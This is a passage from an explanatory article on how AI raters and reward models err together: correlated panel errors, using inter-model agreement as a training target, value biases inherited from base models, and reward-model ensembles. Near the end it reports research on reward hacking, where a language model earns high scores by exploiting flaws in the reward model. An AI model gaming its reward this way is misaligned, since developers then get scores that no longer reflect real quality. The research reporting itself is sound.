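where s is the share of errors that land on the most tempting wrong answer.

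Suppose four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. In Liu's model, where some problems are harder than others, all four are right on 45% of problems and all four are wrong on 9.3%. If they choose between two responses, every error lands on the same wrong answer (s = 1), so a unanimous verdict is right 83% of the time (45/54.3). If they write their own answers and half of all errors land on the same wrong answer, s⁴ is 1/16. All four then agree on a wrong answer on 0.6% of problems (9.3% × 1/16), and a unanimous answer is right 99% of the time.

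Liu's other results fit this explanation. Unanimous answers were right only 70% of the time on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, and 77% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the errors on GPQA arose because the models had learned the same conventions. In one case, all four models gave an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram.

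For questions of fact, a developer can therefore get more from AI raters by having them answer before they see the candidate responses, then favouring the response that matches their answers. Liu tested this by having a panel select from 12 candidate solutions to each problem. The panel's choice was right on 96.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 92.8% to 95.6% for four models trained specifically to score solutions. This method won't help them judge the tone of a condolence letter, since two good letters may have hardly a sentence in common.

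### Agreement between models as a reward

Liu also used agreement to train a model. A small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 school maths problems from a dataset called GSM8K. Liu kept up to two solutions per problem that matched a target answer and trained the model to imitate them. The target was either the model's own most common answer, the majority answer of three other models, or the correct answer. Liu then repeated the experiment with a larger model, of 7 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

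| Target answer | Small model, MATH-500 | Small model, GSM8K | Larger model, MATH-500 | Larger model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own majority | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Other models' majority | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| Correct answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, the small model gained 4.5 points when trained on agreement between other models and 5.5 points when trained on correct answers. This is encouraging for developers who have no answer key. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the noise seems to be large. For the larger model on GSM8K, training on correct answers produced a gain four points smaller than training on agreement, even though correct answers should be at least as good a target. Liu treats only the general ordering as meaningful.

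With the larger model, even the ordering changed on MATH-500. The majority of its own answers did slightly better than the majority of other models' answers, perhaps because a model that is already fairly reliable may not need the others. Liu nevertheless writes that agreement between models matched or beat the model's own majority on every test.

The small model's gain may also have little to do with the variety of the panel. Two of the three other models were maths specialists, so the small model may have benefited from imitating answers that stronger models would also give. To separate the two explanations, Liu would have to use the best of the three models alone as a fourth target.

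### What a correlated panel is good for

A panel worth only two independent raters can still be useful if the developer doesn't know which rater is best. Kohli's best single model beat the panel on most tasks, but Kohli needed the answer key to identify it. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions was worth about 2.6 independent raters, but it outperformed each individual combination.

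Developers can also use disagreement to find likely errors, even when agreement is weak evidence of truth. Kohli's panel was right on 91% of the pairs on which it was unanimous and 63% of the others. If a developer sent every divided pair to human experts, the experts would check 681 pairs, which contain about 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes a similar system, which uses disagreement between six models to decide which labelling rules two education experts should clarify.

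The same approach can save money. Liu first queried two models and queried the other two only when the first pair disagreed. On MATH-500, this matched the 95.6% accuracy of always querying all four, with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four.

None of this identifies the 29 pairs on which Kohli's models agreed and were wrong. A developer has to check a random sample of unanimous verdicts to estimate how common such errors are. Gorbett and colleagues detect some shared errors without an answer key by showing two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share at least one error.

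A developer could adapt this to preferences by showing each pair of responses in both orders. If two AI raters choose the first response both times, they have made the same mistake at least once. All nine of Kohli's models showed some preference for the response labelled A, so this check would probably find such mistakes. But it can't detect raters who prefer the worse response in both orders.

### What the base model adds to the reward model

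Even if every rater is human, the reward model trained on their ratings usually starts as a pretrained language model. Its scores can depend on this *base model* as well as on the ratings.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual goals (*agency*), such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively high scores to words about relationships (*communion*), such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever.

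Developers had trained those ten models in different ways, so the researchers also trained a small Llama model and a small Gemma model on the same preference data with the same settings. The same difference appeared. Before any preference training, the base Llama model already gave more probability to words of agency, and the base Gemma model to words of communion.

Preference data reduced the difference but did not reliably remove it. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early, then stopped changing about a third of the way through training. Christian and colleagues varied the amount of data and concluded that it takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to offset the difference between Llama and Gemma. HelpSteer3-Preference, the public dataset described earlier, has just over 40,000.

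Two further results suggest that 100,000 comparisons isn't a safe threshold. The researchers also trained reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen, which favour communion even more than Gemma does, and 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap with either of the others. A pair of reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That group's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, and it may have preserved the base model's values as well.

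Single words are an unusual test because preference datasets contain few comparisons like "freedom" against "love". The base model probably has more influence here than it would on two long answers about medicine. But users also ask chatbots many things that the raters never saw. Two developers could use the same ratings from a carefully chosen panel, and their reward models might still favour different values where the panel's choices give little guidance.

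### Reward models also resemble one another

Reward models from different developers can also share a bias. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the opinions implied by seven reward models with those of 60 groups of Americans, using 493 questions from public opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and ranked the groups by how close their answers were to these percentages.

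How well a model's opinions matched people's overall depended mostly on the model. But the order of demographic groups, from closest to furthest from a model's opinions, was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People from the South and people with low incomes were generally closer, while Hindus, Buddhists and people who called themselves very liberal were further away. The rankings were very similar across models for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), less similar for ethnicity (0.30), and almost unrelated for citizenship (0.05).

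The models may have learned similar opinions, but fairly flat scores could also explain this. A reward model that gives four answers nearly equal scores will be close to any group whose members are evenly divided, and far from any group that mostly agrees. If several models score answers this way, they will rank the groups in a similar order without favouring anyone's opinions. Three of the seven models also came from a single project, OpenAssistant, which could make the seven look more alike than reward models in general.

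### Ensembles of reward models

Before panels of AI raters became common, researchers tried to reduce a reward model's errors by training several reward models on the same preferences and using the average or the lowest of their scores. This is called an *ensemble*. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, in which a language model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward model, but did not eliminate it, because all the reward models had some of the same flaws. Ensembles did better when each reward model had its own pretraining run than when the models differed only in their later training.

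Christian and colleagues found the difference between Llama and Gemma across several versions and sizes of each, so it isn't an accident of one training run. If a developer trains five reward models on the same Llama model, all five will share its preference for agency, and neither averaging their scores nor taking the lowest will remove that bias.

Building the ensemble on several base models should help more, although Kohli's results suggest a limit, since nine models from seven families were equivalent to only two independent raters on RewardBench. The developer must also choose which base models to include, and because none is neutral, that choice affects which values the ensemble rewards. Combining Llama with Gemma would partly balance agency against communion, and adding Qwen would move the average back towards communion.
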